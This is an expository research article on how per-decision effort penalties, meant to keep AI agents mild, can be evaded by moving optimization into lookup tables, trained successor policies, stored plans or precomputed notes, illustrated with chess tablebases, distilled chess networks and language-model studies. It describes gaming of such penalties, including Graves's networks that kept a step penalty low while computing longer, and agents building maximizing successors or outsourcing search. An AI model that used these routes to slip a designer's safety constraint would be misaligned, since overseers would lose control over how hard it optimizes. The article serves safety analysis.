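# Evading per-decision effort penalties by moving optimization into training or precomputation

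## What a per-decision effort penalty is and why one would use it

A per-decision effort penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's score that grows with the computation the agent spends choosing each action. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers use the penalty for safety, because it gives the agent a reason to stop searching early, which makes it less likely to find a strange and harmful way of scoring well. But the penalty covers only computation spent choosing actions. The agent, or the process that trains it, can reduce the penalty without optimizing any less by searching beforehand and storing the result in a lookup table, a trained policy that takes little computation to run, or a ready-made plan. Displacement means moving optimization in this way from decision time to an earlier time or another system, where it isn't penalized.

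### Hard optimization and small errors

Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want from a system, so they specify a proxy, such as the score in a video game, that agrees with the real aim in most cases. A strong optimizer is more likely than a weak one to find the cases where the two disagree. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that learns a game by trial and error with the score as its reward. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it exploits the glitch and neglects the parts of the game its programmers cared about. A more capable learner finds more glitches, so extra capability can make the result worse for the programmers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new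 ones. More optimization improves results on both the proxy and the real aim up to some level, after which the two diverge.

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment separates two difficulties: small errors in a goal are very hard to avoid, and a powerful optimizer puts whatever goal it has under enormous pressure. Mild optimization is meant to address the second by having the agent pursue its goal well enough and then stop, without searching for extreme ways to score higher.

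Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the idea with an AI that is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. It does not fill galaxies with pink cars or keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

A modest goal is not enough to get this behavior. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI is never quite certain that the first is pink, and it ranks a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 above one that succeeds with probability 0.999. More pink cars and more checking always raise the probability of success a little. Arbital also considers a rule that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. That rule allows mild plans but doesn't require them, because it also accepts a plan with an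 expected utility of 0.99999999 and might accept the plan of replacing oneself with a maximizer. For a related reason, the entry does not count "build a second AI that optimizes hard" as a mild solution, even if building it would take the first AI very little effort.

Taylor and colleagues made mild optimization one of eight research areas in their survey and described it as wide open. In their examples, an AI told to make paperclips uses every resource and trick it has to make as many as physics allows. If told to make only 1,000, it uses them all to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults. If a penalty for side effects is added, it works just as hard to keep bystanders from noticing anything. One would like to tell the system not to try so hard, but in 2016 nobody had a formal way to say this, since it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization". The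 closest methods in use were makeshift. Machine-learning practitioners stopped training early to avoid overfitting, and makers of chess programs limited search depth so that people could enjoy playing against them.

As a first step, the survey suggested looking for a term in the objective that penalizes a system for displaying high intelligence. It added that a designer could tune a system's capabilities down until it achieved only good-enough results, but this would work only if the system did not then outsource its computation to its environment.

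### The penalty as a sum

Computation is an obvious candidate for the missing measure. Comparing options takes processing steps, and a designer can count the steps and put a price on each. Under a per-decision effort penalty the agent maximizes

E[U] − λ · E[k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ]

where E stands for the expected value, U is the utility of the outcome and n is the number of decisions the agent makes. The term kᵢ is the computation that the agent spends on decision i, after the situation has arisen and before it acts. The weight λ is the price of one unit of computation, in units of utility.

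The sum excludes everything else. It has no term for the training that set the agent's weights, however long that took, for memory, or for the work of carrying out a chosen action. If an action starts a computation on another machine, that computation is a consequence of the action and affects the total only through U. Search done before situation i arose does not enter kᵢ either. If the agent did that search while choosing an earlier action, the sum counts it once, in the term for that earlier choice. If the agent did it between decisions, or its designers did it, the sum does not count it at all.

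Kinniment draws nearly the same boundary. She writes about embedded agents, whose thinking is a physical process in the world they act on, so a utility function can refer to it. In her model, the agent receives the utility of the strategy it plays minus a penalty on the computation used to search for that strategy. The penalty excludes the computation used to execute the strategy. She doubts that anyone could separate the two in a real system. A practical version would probably penalize both, and would then favor strategies that take little computation to execute as well as to find. She lists how training computation bears on the scheme as a question for later work.

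### The ticket machine

She uses a slot machine to argue that such a penalty produces mildness. Each ticket costs c and shows a random number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash only the best one. A ticket stands for a strategy, its number for how well the strategy would do at the task, and c for the computation needed to generate and evaluate one strategy.

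Let x be the best ticket so far. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x. When it does, its value lies on average halfway between x and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − x)/2. One more ticket therefore gains (1 − x)²/2 on average. The player should keep buying while this is more than c, and stop as soon as x reaches

x = 1 − √(2c).

It is enough to look one ticket ahead, because if the next ticket is not worth its price now, no later ticket will be. The best ticket so far never gets worse, and the expected gain from another ticket shrinks as x rises.

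When c = 0.005, the player stops once she gets a ticket of 0.9 or higher. One ticket in ten is that high, so she buys about ten and spends 0.05. The results for other prices are below.

| Price per ticket | Stops at | Tickets bought, on average | Value cashed, on average | Total spent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
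| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

She buys no tickets if the price is above 0.5. If tickets are free, she keeps buying until she gets a perfect 1. The number of tickets she buys varies as 1/√(2c), where c is the price per ticket, so a designer has to raise the price a hundredfold to cut the search to a tenth.

This could matter for safety. Suppose that the top one in a million strategies, those above 0.999999, get their scores by exploiting an error in the goal. The player who stops at 0.9 cashes a ticket that is equally likely to lie anywhere in the top tenth, so she gets one of these bad strategies about once in 100,000 games, whereas the player with free tickets gets one every time. In this model, a player who pays for tickets acts as a quantilizer, a design that picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the best, and that Taylor and colleagues regard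 as promising. The ticket price determines the fraction, which is √(2c).

The player is an ordinary maximizer throughout. She has no rule for when a ticket is good enough, and her stopping point follows from the cost of tickets. This is part of the appeal, because an agent that satisfices, accepting anything above a fixed bar, may be willing to turn itself into a maximizer, whereas this agent already is one. Kinniment suggests that the agent might therefore stay mild even if it can rewrite itself.

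Her model assumes that every draw incurs the same penalty, that the draws are independent, that the agent has correct beliefs about the distribution, and that the penalty captures the search perfectly. She calls the argument rough and exploratory and does not really expect a straightforward version to work in actual agents, although she argues that even a flawed penalty would be partly protected against gaming by its own effect on the agent. The penalty limits how many strategies the agent examines, but the quality of the best one also depends on where the strategies come from. If the machine printed only tickets above 0.99, the player would have an extreme strategy after buying one ticket.

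Effort penalties can also reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limits on the optimization a system does at runtime and rejects them as a poor tradeoff because they restrict planning and execution uniformly. A hard cap would do that, but a penalty is more selective. In a small example from *Learning When to Think* (2026), an agent can think for one to four steps. The extra steps add nothing in easy situations, while in a hard one each adds 1/4 to the value of the decision. With any constant penalty per step between 0 and 1/4, the agent does best to take one step in the easy situations and all four in the hard one. Above 1/4, it takes one step everywhere. A constant penalty can therefore let effort vary with difficulty, but a designer who sets it slightly too high can lose all the useful extra thinking at once. The objection also keeps some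 force because a penalty that never reduced the agent's performance would hardly be restraining its search.

### Charges of this kind in practice

Engineers have used such penalties, mostly to save computation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn how many processing steps to take on each input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward. In Graves's version, an added unit outputs a halting value after every step, and the network moves to the next input once these values add up to 0.99. Training minimizes the prediction error plus τ times a "ponder cost". The ponder cost is the total number of steps over the sequence, plus a fractional remainder for each input. The remainders let the training algorithm adjust the halting values. Without the penalty, the network tends to keep computing for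 as long as it can, because that postpones its errors.

On one test, the network had to determine whether a string of up to 64 ones and minus ones contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the mechanism got almost 40 percent of cases wrong, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With the mechanism and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 percent. The behavior was quite sensitive to τ, and Graves had no principled way to choose it. Training each network took roughly 16 million weight updates, and the ponder cost includes none of that work.

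He also reports an early case of evasion. The network's answer is an average of its outputs at each step, weighted by the halting values, and a natural alternative is to penalize the average number of steps under the same weights. Networks trained with that penalty kept it low while still doing a long computation. They put nearly all the weight on the first step, kept computing with almost no weight on the later steps, and then made the last output so large that it dominated the average anyway.

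*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the penalty with a training term that pushes the network towards an expected number of steps, which the designer chooses. Strictly speaking, this term is not an effort penalty, because it can also penalize thinking too little. On the same kind of task, the network settled at about three steps when the expected number was set to ten, but failed to learn the task when it was set to roughly one.

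More recent work gives the choice to agents that act. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, trained agents on Atari games and subtracted a fixed c from the reward at every new decision. The agents could decide between 1.5 and 12 times a second by choosing how long to hold each action, and they decided less often as c rose. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) penalizes each token, or word fragment, of the plans that language-model agents write before acting.

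In other work, the cost of planning is elapsed time. In the games in *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), the world keeps moving while the agent plans, so a deeper plan arrives later. The paper traces to Good (1952) and Herbert Simon's bounded rationality the idea that a rational agent must also reason about how much to think. Russell and Wefald made this idea operational in 1991 by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) distinguishes costs that a designer writes into the objective from the cost of elapsed time. Only the designer's costs are penalties in the sense of the sum above.

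### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge's post for the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimization that a per-decision effort penalty would treat differently. Direct optimization solves each case when it comes, as when a chess program searches a tree of possible moves from the current position and picks the best branch. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from cases to solutions, so that a new case takes only one pass through the learned function. The term comes from statistics, and refers to spreading the considerable work of collecting solved cases and fitting the function over every later use. Many systems combine the two. The agents of Muppidi and colleagues, for example, run a tree search when they have time, and in the meantime they act on the planner's own network without any search, which takes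 about two milliseconds per move. A per-decision effort penalty would count the full tree search, but for the network it would count only the two milliseconds and not the training that made its quick answers good.

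## Three forms of stored optimization: lookup tables, successor policies and stored plans

An agent can store the results of earlier optimization for use in later decisions in three main forms. A lookup table lists an action for each situation it covers. A successor policy is a trained system that uses little compute and makes decisions in place of the agent that made it. A stored plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that the agent works out in advance and carries out with little further thought.

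Working systems already use stored results of these kinds, mostly in chess and in language models. People built them to get exact answers, faster replies or lower costs, not to evade an effort penalty. Their results therefore show what stored optimization can do, but not whether a penalized agent would use it.

### Lookup tables

An endgame tablebase lists every legal chess position with a given small set of pieces and records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with perfect play. Programs build these tables backwards from checkmate. King and queen against king, for example, has about 37,000 positions, ignoring mirror images. The program first marks every checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can reach a checkmate in one move, then those in which every Black move leads to a marked position, and so on, one half-move further from mate each time. When a round adds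 nothing new, the remaining positions are draws. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program must finish the smaller tables first.

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, a six-core desktop computer needed about five days to generate all endings with up to six pieces in Syzygy, a widely used table format. Seven pieces would take the same computer about 175 times as long, or more than two years, and would need about a terabyte of working memory. Bojun Guo completed the seven-piece tables in 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, on the chess site Lichess, this took him five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

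During a game, the player lists the legal moves, looks up each resulting position, and picks the best move. Lichess' *Op1* describes the lookups in a partial eight-piece table the site put online in 2025. The server converts the position into an index number, finds the right compressed block with a binary search, reads the block from disk and decompresses enough of it to get one value. One lookup is enough if the server correctly guesses which side is winning, but a draw or a wrong guess takes two. A player with 20 legal moves therefore needs 20 to 40 lookups.

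These few lookups can replace a very large search. In one seven-piece position that revoof mentions, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture, which is far too long for a program to find by searching forward during a game. *Op1* also gives an example that both methods can solve, a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov in which only one move saves Black. FinalGen, a program from 2012, was the first to settle the position, but it has to analyze each new position from scratch. The eight-piece table confirms the answer immediately. Under a per-decision effort penalty, a player using FinalGen would be penalized for the whole analysis, while a player using the table would make the same move and be penalized only for the lookups.

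A table fails when it does not include the situation at hand. The partial eight-piece table includes only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. These make up 1.3 percent of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players actually reach. In the other half, the player has to search or guess. Coverage therefore depends much more on which situations come up than on how many are possible.

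A table is also exact only for the question its makers computed. The eight-piece table omits the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of its wins would be draws in a real game. The Syzygy tables include the rule.

### Successor policies

A successor policy is a network trained to reproduce the answers that a slow process found for a large number of cases. Only the network's weights need to be kept. At decision time, the network outputs a choice after a fixed amount of computation. Unlike a lookup table, it also gives an answer in situations that the slow process never solved, though the answer may be wrong.

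Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, searched every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single process about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. The network rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without explicitly searching through the replies.

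Memory alone cannot explain the results, because the network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles although only 1.33 percent of the starting positions were in its training data. In fast games on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Elo is the standard scale of playing strength, on which a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent. The network learned much of what the search found, but not all of it. In a tournament among the programs in the study, it was 412 points behind Stockfish at the setting that had produced its training data.

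The network's input included the current board but not the earlier moves, so it could not plan to avoid a draw by repetition. When several moves seemed certain to win, it also sometimes switched between winning plans and never finished the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move in those positions, which brought back a little search at decision time.

Ruoss and colleagues also call their models too slow to be practical in tournaments that limit computation, and they do not compare the operations per move with Stockfish's. Their result shows that training can store much of what a search finds, but it does not show that using the stored version takes less computation than searching.

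Later work addressed the cost. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. They designed the network around the geometry of the chessboard. It can choose a move in a single pass, or, for more computation, compare the positions after each legal move. They tested it against the earlier networks:

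| Network | How it chooses | Operations per move, in billions | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | Rates each legal move | 14.2 | 2044 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million | Rates each legal move | 215 | 2257 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | Rates each legal move | 427 | 2299 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 191 million | Single pass | 7.6 | 2374 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 191 million | Compares the resulting positions | 152 | 2466 |

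The newer network in a single pass was slightly stronger than the largest older one and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation.

How much search still adds depends on the network. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess networks that follow instructions about style, reports that a model called ChessLFM gained about 310 rating points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. The study's three networks, which do not search, were about as strong as the searching version of ChessLFM or slightly stronger. By contrast, the system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 when it played from its network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Most of its strength came from decision-time search, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

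A successor policy is least reliable where the situation differs from its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's preferred moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which choose moves by searching. The network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against five versions of an engine adapted to such variants. It still made legal moves 99 percent of the time in Chess960 and 96 percent in Horde, so its knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to unfamiliar games better than its ability to choose good moves.

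Its Lichess rating in Chess960, where it played both humans and programs, was about the same as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on patterns and memorized openings, which help less when the pieces are shuffled, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This fits the contrast in Conjecture's post between the two kinds of optimization. A tree search needs only the rules and enough computation to handle a new position, while an amortized system depends on how well its learned function generalizes.

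### Stored plans and stored reasoning

To make a stored plan, an agent forecasts the situations it will meet, compares sequences of actions against that forecast, and keeps the best sequence. Later it only has to check where it is in the plan and take the next action. If the plan has branches, it also checks which expected event has happened.

The weak point of a stored plan is its forecast. If a plan has 20 steps and no branches, and each step independently has a 95 percent chance of going as expected, the whole plan goes as expected only 36 percent of the time. Branches help, but their number grows quickly. If each step can turn out in two ways, a plan for ten decisions that covers every outcome must specify 1,023 actions, which makes it a lookup table with an entry for every possible history. A smaller plan has to leave out events the agent considers unlikely.

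*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested a method similar to a stored plan, except that language models store reasoning instead of actions. A model often has access to the background of a question, such as a document or a body of code, long before the question arrives. Lin and colleagues gave models only this background and told them to draw inferences that might be useful later. When the question came, the model received these inferences in place of the original background and answered with a much smaller token budget. The stored reasoning is useful only if the model anticipates what people will ask.

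In one of their test problems, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. Alice goes first. From this alone, a model can work out that the player to move loses exactly when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The model is then asked how many stack sizes up to 2024 let Bob force a win. With the pattern already in its notes, it only has to count the sizes that fit.

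Lin and colleagues split two sets of mathematics problems into background and question in this way. With the notes, models needed about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy, although OpenAI's o1 gained little. Using more computation to write the notes raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on school-level problems and 18 percent on competition problems. The advantage depended on a tight budget at question time. When models could write long answers to the school-level problems, those without notes did slightly better, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. On a software task, exploring the code beforehand reduced later token use by a factor of up to about 1.5 when budgets were low, but agents without notes again did better when budgets were high.

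The saving also depended on how many questions shared the same background. Lin and colleagues assumed that tokens at question time cost ten times as much as earlier tokens, because fast responses cost more to provide. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with one. The notes were harder to justify when there were only a few questions. A per-decision effort penalty would not count the earlier tokens, so it would favor writing notes even for a single question, as long as they saved some work later.

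Lin and colleagues also used another language model to estimate how predictable each question was from its background, and found that the notes helped more when the question was more predictable. They suggest that ordinary reasoning after the question may be better for questions that are hard to foresee or unrelated to the background.

Several groups have since extended the idea. *Panini* (2026) converts material into a linked network of questions and answers when storing it. It had the best average performance on six question-answering benchmarks, while giving the answering model 2 to 30 times fewer tokens than competing methods. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, store the results in the model itself. Their model periodically stops, makes several passes over recent text, updates some of its weights and clears the text from its working memory. More passes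 improved results, especially on examples that required deeper reasoning, and did not increase the time per prediction afterwards. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) takes a similar approach. Training its model with N passes takes about N times as much compute, again without slowing later output. Reasoning stored this way is hard to distinguish from a successor policy, because both are weights improved by earlier computation.

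### A criterion for displacement

These examples suggest a test for whether optimization has moved to where the penalty doesn't apply. When two methods make the same decisions, the second has displaced optimization if it incurs a smaller penalty than the first but its actions reflect selection that is at least as strong.

One can measure that selection by the share of available options that would score at least as well as the chosen one, with a smaller share meaning stronger selection. At a price of 0.005, the player at Kinniment's slot machine cashes a ticket from the top tenth. Suppose someone ran the machine overnight and left her the best of a thousand tickets, which will usually be in the top half percent. She buys no tickets herself, so her charge falls to zero even though the selection is stronger.

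This test needs one more condition, because a better algorithm can also pass it. Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. It finds a move as good as a full search to the same depth would, with less work. The skipped work was unnecessary, so the program has not moved it elsewhere. Optimization is displaced only if a search for high-scoring options took place somewhere the charge does not cover, and the strength of the selection depends on that search. One can check this by removing the stored result, holding the charge fixed and seeing whether the choices get worse.

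By this criterion, the endgame tables achieve full displacement for the positions they cover. Lin and colleagues' notes also do so at low token budgets, where accuracy stays the same and the effort penalty falls by about four-fifths. Successor policies usually achieve only partial displacement. The network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 412 points below the search it imitated, so it preserved only part of the selection, and it is unclear how much less computation it used.

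The criterion is harder to apply outside games. A chess position has a definite list of legal moves, and playing strength roughly measures how good the choices are. For an agent that can write any program or send any message, the share depends on how one lists the options. This is a form of the measurement problem that Taylor and colleagues left open.

### Hard cases

Different orders of moves can lead to the same chess position, so programs keep a temporary table of the positions they have already evaluated. Reusing these cached results saves work, but there is no displacement because the penalty already covered the original search. If the program fills the same table while its opponent is thinking, the penalty doesn't cover that search. The stored values can be identical in both cases, so the table alone doesn't show whether the program has avoided the penalty.

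Ordinary learning can lower an agent's effort penalty without displacing optimization. An agent that learns where its owner keeps the paint needs less time to plan how to paint a car, but its earlier work was observation, not a search through plans. Learning which plan scores best does displace optimization, because the agent or its training process has compared plans and stored the best one. One way to distinguish the two is to change the goal. If the agent now has to paint a fence, knowing where the owner keeps the paint still helps, but a stored plan for painting the car does not.

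In most systems, training both selects behavior by its score and teaches facts about the world, and the two are hard to separate within the same weights. Almost any trained system will therefore contain some optimization that the per-decision penalty did not count. It is more useful for a designer to ask how much the amount of this optimization changes when the penalty is introduced than whether there is any.

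Conjecture's post summarizes cognitive science research which finds that people act almost entirely from learned responses when a task is familiar or they are under heavy mental load, though they can still plan when a problem is new and difficult. For example, a driver might once have compared every route to work and now take the best one out of habit. If the penalty covers only her thinking on each trip, her habit meets the criterion even though she never meant to avoid the penalty, because the criterion doesn't depend on intent. If she instead took the first route she found and never compared it with another, her habit takes just as little thought, but no optimization was moved into earlier work because she never searched for a better route.

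A chess player who follows a book of openings benefits from centuries of analysis by other people but is penalized only for the effort of reading it. This is displacement too, because the quality of the moves depends on a search that the penalty does not cover. By the same criterion, it would also be displacement if an agent wrote the same book for itself overnight. The players' book may still be harmless, because people chose its moves for reasons that they could explain and other players could check. The criterion identifies only where the optimization took place, so the safety of the result has to be judged separately.

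Arbital uses the thermostat to show that optimization can continue in the environment through something much simpler than a second agent. Someone who installs a thermostat no longer has to decide every hour whether to turn on the heating, yet the room stays at the chosen temperature. The device compares one reading with one setting and switches the heating on or off. If an agent works out this rule while choosing to install the device, the effort penalty covers that work. The later switching involves hardly any search, so almost no optimization has been moved outside the penalty.

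Instead of the thermostat, the agent could install a controller that simulates thousands of heating schedules every hour and picks the best. The effort penalty for installing it could be the same, but this is clearly displacement, because the search now runs on a machine that the penalty does not cover. Between these two devices there could be a series of others, each searching slightly more than the last, so any line between them would have to be a limit on the amount of unpenalized search.

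## When moving the work pays: reuse, coverage and price

Producing a table, a trained network or a plan also takes work, so moving optimization out of decision time can increase total computation. Whether it lowers the agent's penalty depends on how many decisions the stored result serves (its reuse), the share of situations in which it gives a good action (its coverage), and how much of the earlier work the penalty counts.

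### The break-even condition

Suppose that choosing an action by search takes s steps of computation and looking up a stored action takes l steps. Producing the stored results takes p steps, and the penalty charges for these at a fraction m of the normal rate. Over N decisions, the lookups save N(s − l) steps, so moving the work pays when

N(s − l) > m·p + L.

L is the loss from errors in the stored results, expressed in steps. If the errors reduce utility by u units in total and the penalty is λ units per step, then L = u/λ.

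In an invented example, s = 100, l = 1, p = 10,000 and there are no errors. If the penalty counts precomputation in full (m = 1), the lookups have to save more than 10,000 steps. Each one saves 99, so moving the work is worthwhile from the 102nd decision. If m = 0, it is worthwhile from the first. The same per-decision effort penalty can give either value: m = 1 if the agent plans ahead while choosing an earlier action, and m = 0 if it plans between decisions. Lin and colleagues price tokens at question time at ten times the price of earlier tokens, which corresponds to m = 0.1 and would make the table in this example worthwhile from the 11th decision.

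Incomplete coverage raises the break-even point. If the table covers a share q of the situations, the agent still has to search in the others after the lookup fails, and the average saving per decision falls to qs − l. With half the situations covered and m = 1, the table yields a net saving from the 205th decision. With 1 percent covered, the lookups take as much effort as they save, so the table never yields a net saving, even if producing it incurred no penalty.

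When the penalty counts all computation in full, an agent can often do better by searching each situation when it first arises and caching the answer than by working ahead. Suppose the 10,000 steps came from searching 100 equally likely situations one by one. After 102 decisions, an agent that cached answers as it went would have met about 64 of the situations and used about 6,500 steps, compared with 10,102 for the agent with the finished table. Under such a penalty, working ahead makes sense mainly when solving many cases together takes fewer steps than solving them separately, as with endgame tables. Otherwise, precomputation is attractive only if the penalty gives earlier computation less weight.

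Because of the loss term, a designer who raises the penalty per step to make the agent milder also makes cruder stored results worth using. Suppose m = 0 and the stored actions are worse than searched ones by 0.05 units of utility on average. If the penalty is 0.0001 per step, each lookup saves only about 0.01 and the agent keeps searching. If it is 0.001, each lookup saves about 0.1 and the agent switches to the table. The agent would respond to the higher penalty by searching less, which reduces the possible saving, but this need not cancel the effect. In Kinniment's slot machine example, the player's total spending still rises with the ticket price.

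The loss can also be negative. The penalty makes the agent stop searching early, but if m = 0, nothing stops the precomputation early, so the stored actions may be better than any the agent would have found by itself.

### The same trade-off in language models

Developers of language models solve a problem of this kind with m = 1, because they pay for training as well as use. A model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training and two for each token in use. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard guide to how large a model to train and on how much data, count only the training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a given quality with the fewest operations over its whole lifetime. They found that the more tokens a model will process in use, the smaller it should be and the longer its training should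 last:

| Size under the Chinchilla laws | Expected tokens in use | Best size over the lifetime | Saving in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 7 billion | 17% |
| 30 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 13.6 billion | 28% |

In the second case, the smaller model needs 2.84 times as much training data. The developer also has to estimate demand before training starts, and if the model turns out to be unpopular, the extra training is wasted.

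Sardana and colleagues do not consider free training, but under their formula, if training is free (m = 0), a smaller model with more data is always better. As the data grows without limit, the best size approaches about a tenth of the Chinchilla size. The true limit may be higher, because they also found that the usual fit overestimates the value of extra data in very long training runs. Developers have already moved far in this direction. According to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times what the Chinchilla laws recommend. The paper adds that the supply of useful training data limits how far this can go.

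### One ticket for many decisions

In Kinniment's model, the player cashes her best ticket once. Suppose instead that she can cash the same ticket at N decisions, and that she pays m·c for each ticket, where c is the full price. One more ticket now gains (1 − x)²/2 on average at every one of the N decisions, so she keeps buying while N(1 − x)²/2 is more than mc, and stops when her best ticket reaches

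x = 1 − √(2mc/N).

The table below shows the results for m = 1 and c = 0.005. The last column gives her chance of ending up with one of the strategies above 0.999999, which in the earlier example scored well only by exploiting an error in the goal.

| Decisions served | Stops at | Tickets bought, on average | Spent per decision, on average | Chance of a bad strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 in 100,000 |
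| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,000 |

She incurs the full penalty for every ticket in this table, yet she searches a hundred times as much when the ticket serves 10,000 decisions as when it serves one, because reuse multiplies the value of a good ticket but not the penalty for it. Reuse therefore weakens even a penalty that covers every computation. To keep the stopping point at 0.9 for 10,000 decisions, a designer would have to raise the penalty per ticket from 0.005 to 50. Reuse also makes a bad draw worse, since she follows the bad strategy 10,000 times.

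If m = 0, the search has no stopping point short of a perfect 1. Only the available time and hardware, or a fall in the value of further search, limit it. The value of further precomputation can fall. When Lin and colleagues had a model write several sets of notes on the same school-level problem and gave it all of them at question time, five sets generally worked better than ten.

The calculation assumes that the ticket is equally useful for every decision. If it works for only a share q of them and is useless for the rest, qN replaces N. A ticket that works for 25 of 100 decisions has a stopping point of 0.98 instead of 0.99.

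Work done in advance can also weaken the penalty without replacing the search at decision time, by reducing the computation each attempt needs. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fixes the amount of computation a language model may use on a problem and lets smaller models use it for more attempts. Under this rule, the best use of a training budget shifts towards smaller models trained for longer than the Chinchilla laws recommend. At the slot machine, this would be like paying in advance for cheaper tickets. If the ticket price falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, the player's stopping point for a single decision rises from 0.9 to 0.99, although the penalty still applies to every ticket she buys.

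### When situations are new

Reuse depends on the same or similar situations recurring. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a simple model of how training should respond when situations do not recur, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimizer because it selects a model by its performance. A trained model that itself searches for good outputs is a mesa-optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so choosing from the best 1/1,024 of the options takes ten bits.

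In this model, N is the number of different situations in the environment, which they call instances, and not the number of decisions. Each instance needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that searches, and this model then contributes x bits in whichever instance it meets. Training divides the other P − f(x) bits among the N instances, to tune the model's stored responses to each. The total for one instance is

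(P − f(x))/N + x,

and training chooses x to make this as large as possible. As N grows, the stored part gets thinner while the run-time part does not, so diverse environments favor models that search.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a time penalty on the trained model to make training precompute more, but their formula omits it. A simple way to add it is to subtract a penalty of k for each bit of run-time optimization, so that training maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x − kx. The next table uses invented values, P = 1000 and f(x) = x², for which the best choice is x = N(1 − k)/2. Since training has only 1,000 bits, x cannot exceed about 31.6. The totals are the bits of optimization behind each action, before subtracting the penalty.

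| Instances (N) | Run-time bits, k = 0 | Total, k = 0 | Run-time bits, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 2.5 | 101.9 | 100 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 15 | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| 200 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 5 |

With 10 instances, a charge of 0.5 halves the run-time optimization but lowers the total by less than 1 percent. A designer who looked only at run-time optimization would think the agent had become much milder. With 60 instances, the same charge lowers the total by 12 percent. When k = 1, the model does not search at all, so only the stored part, P/N, remains. Compared with no charge, the total is then 2 percent lower with 10 instances, 47 percent lower with 60 and 84 percent lower with 200.

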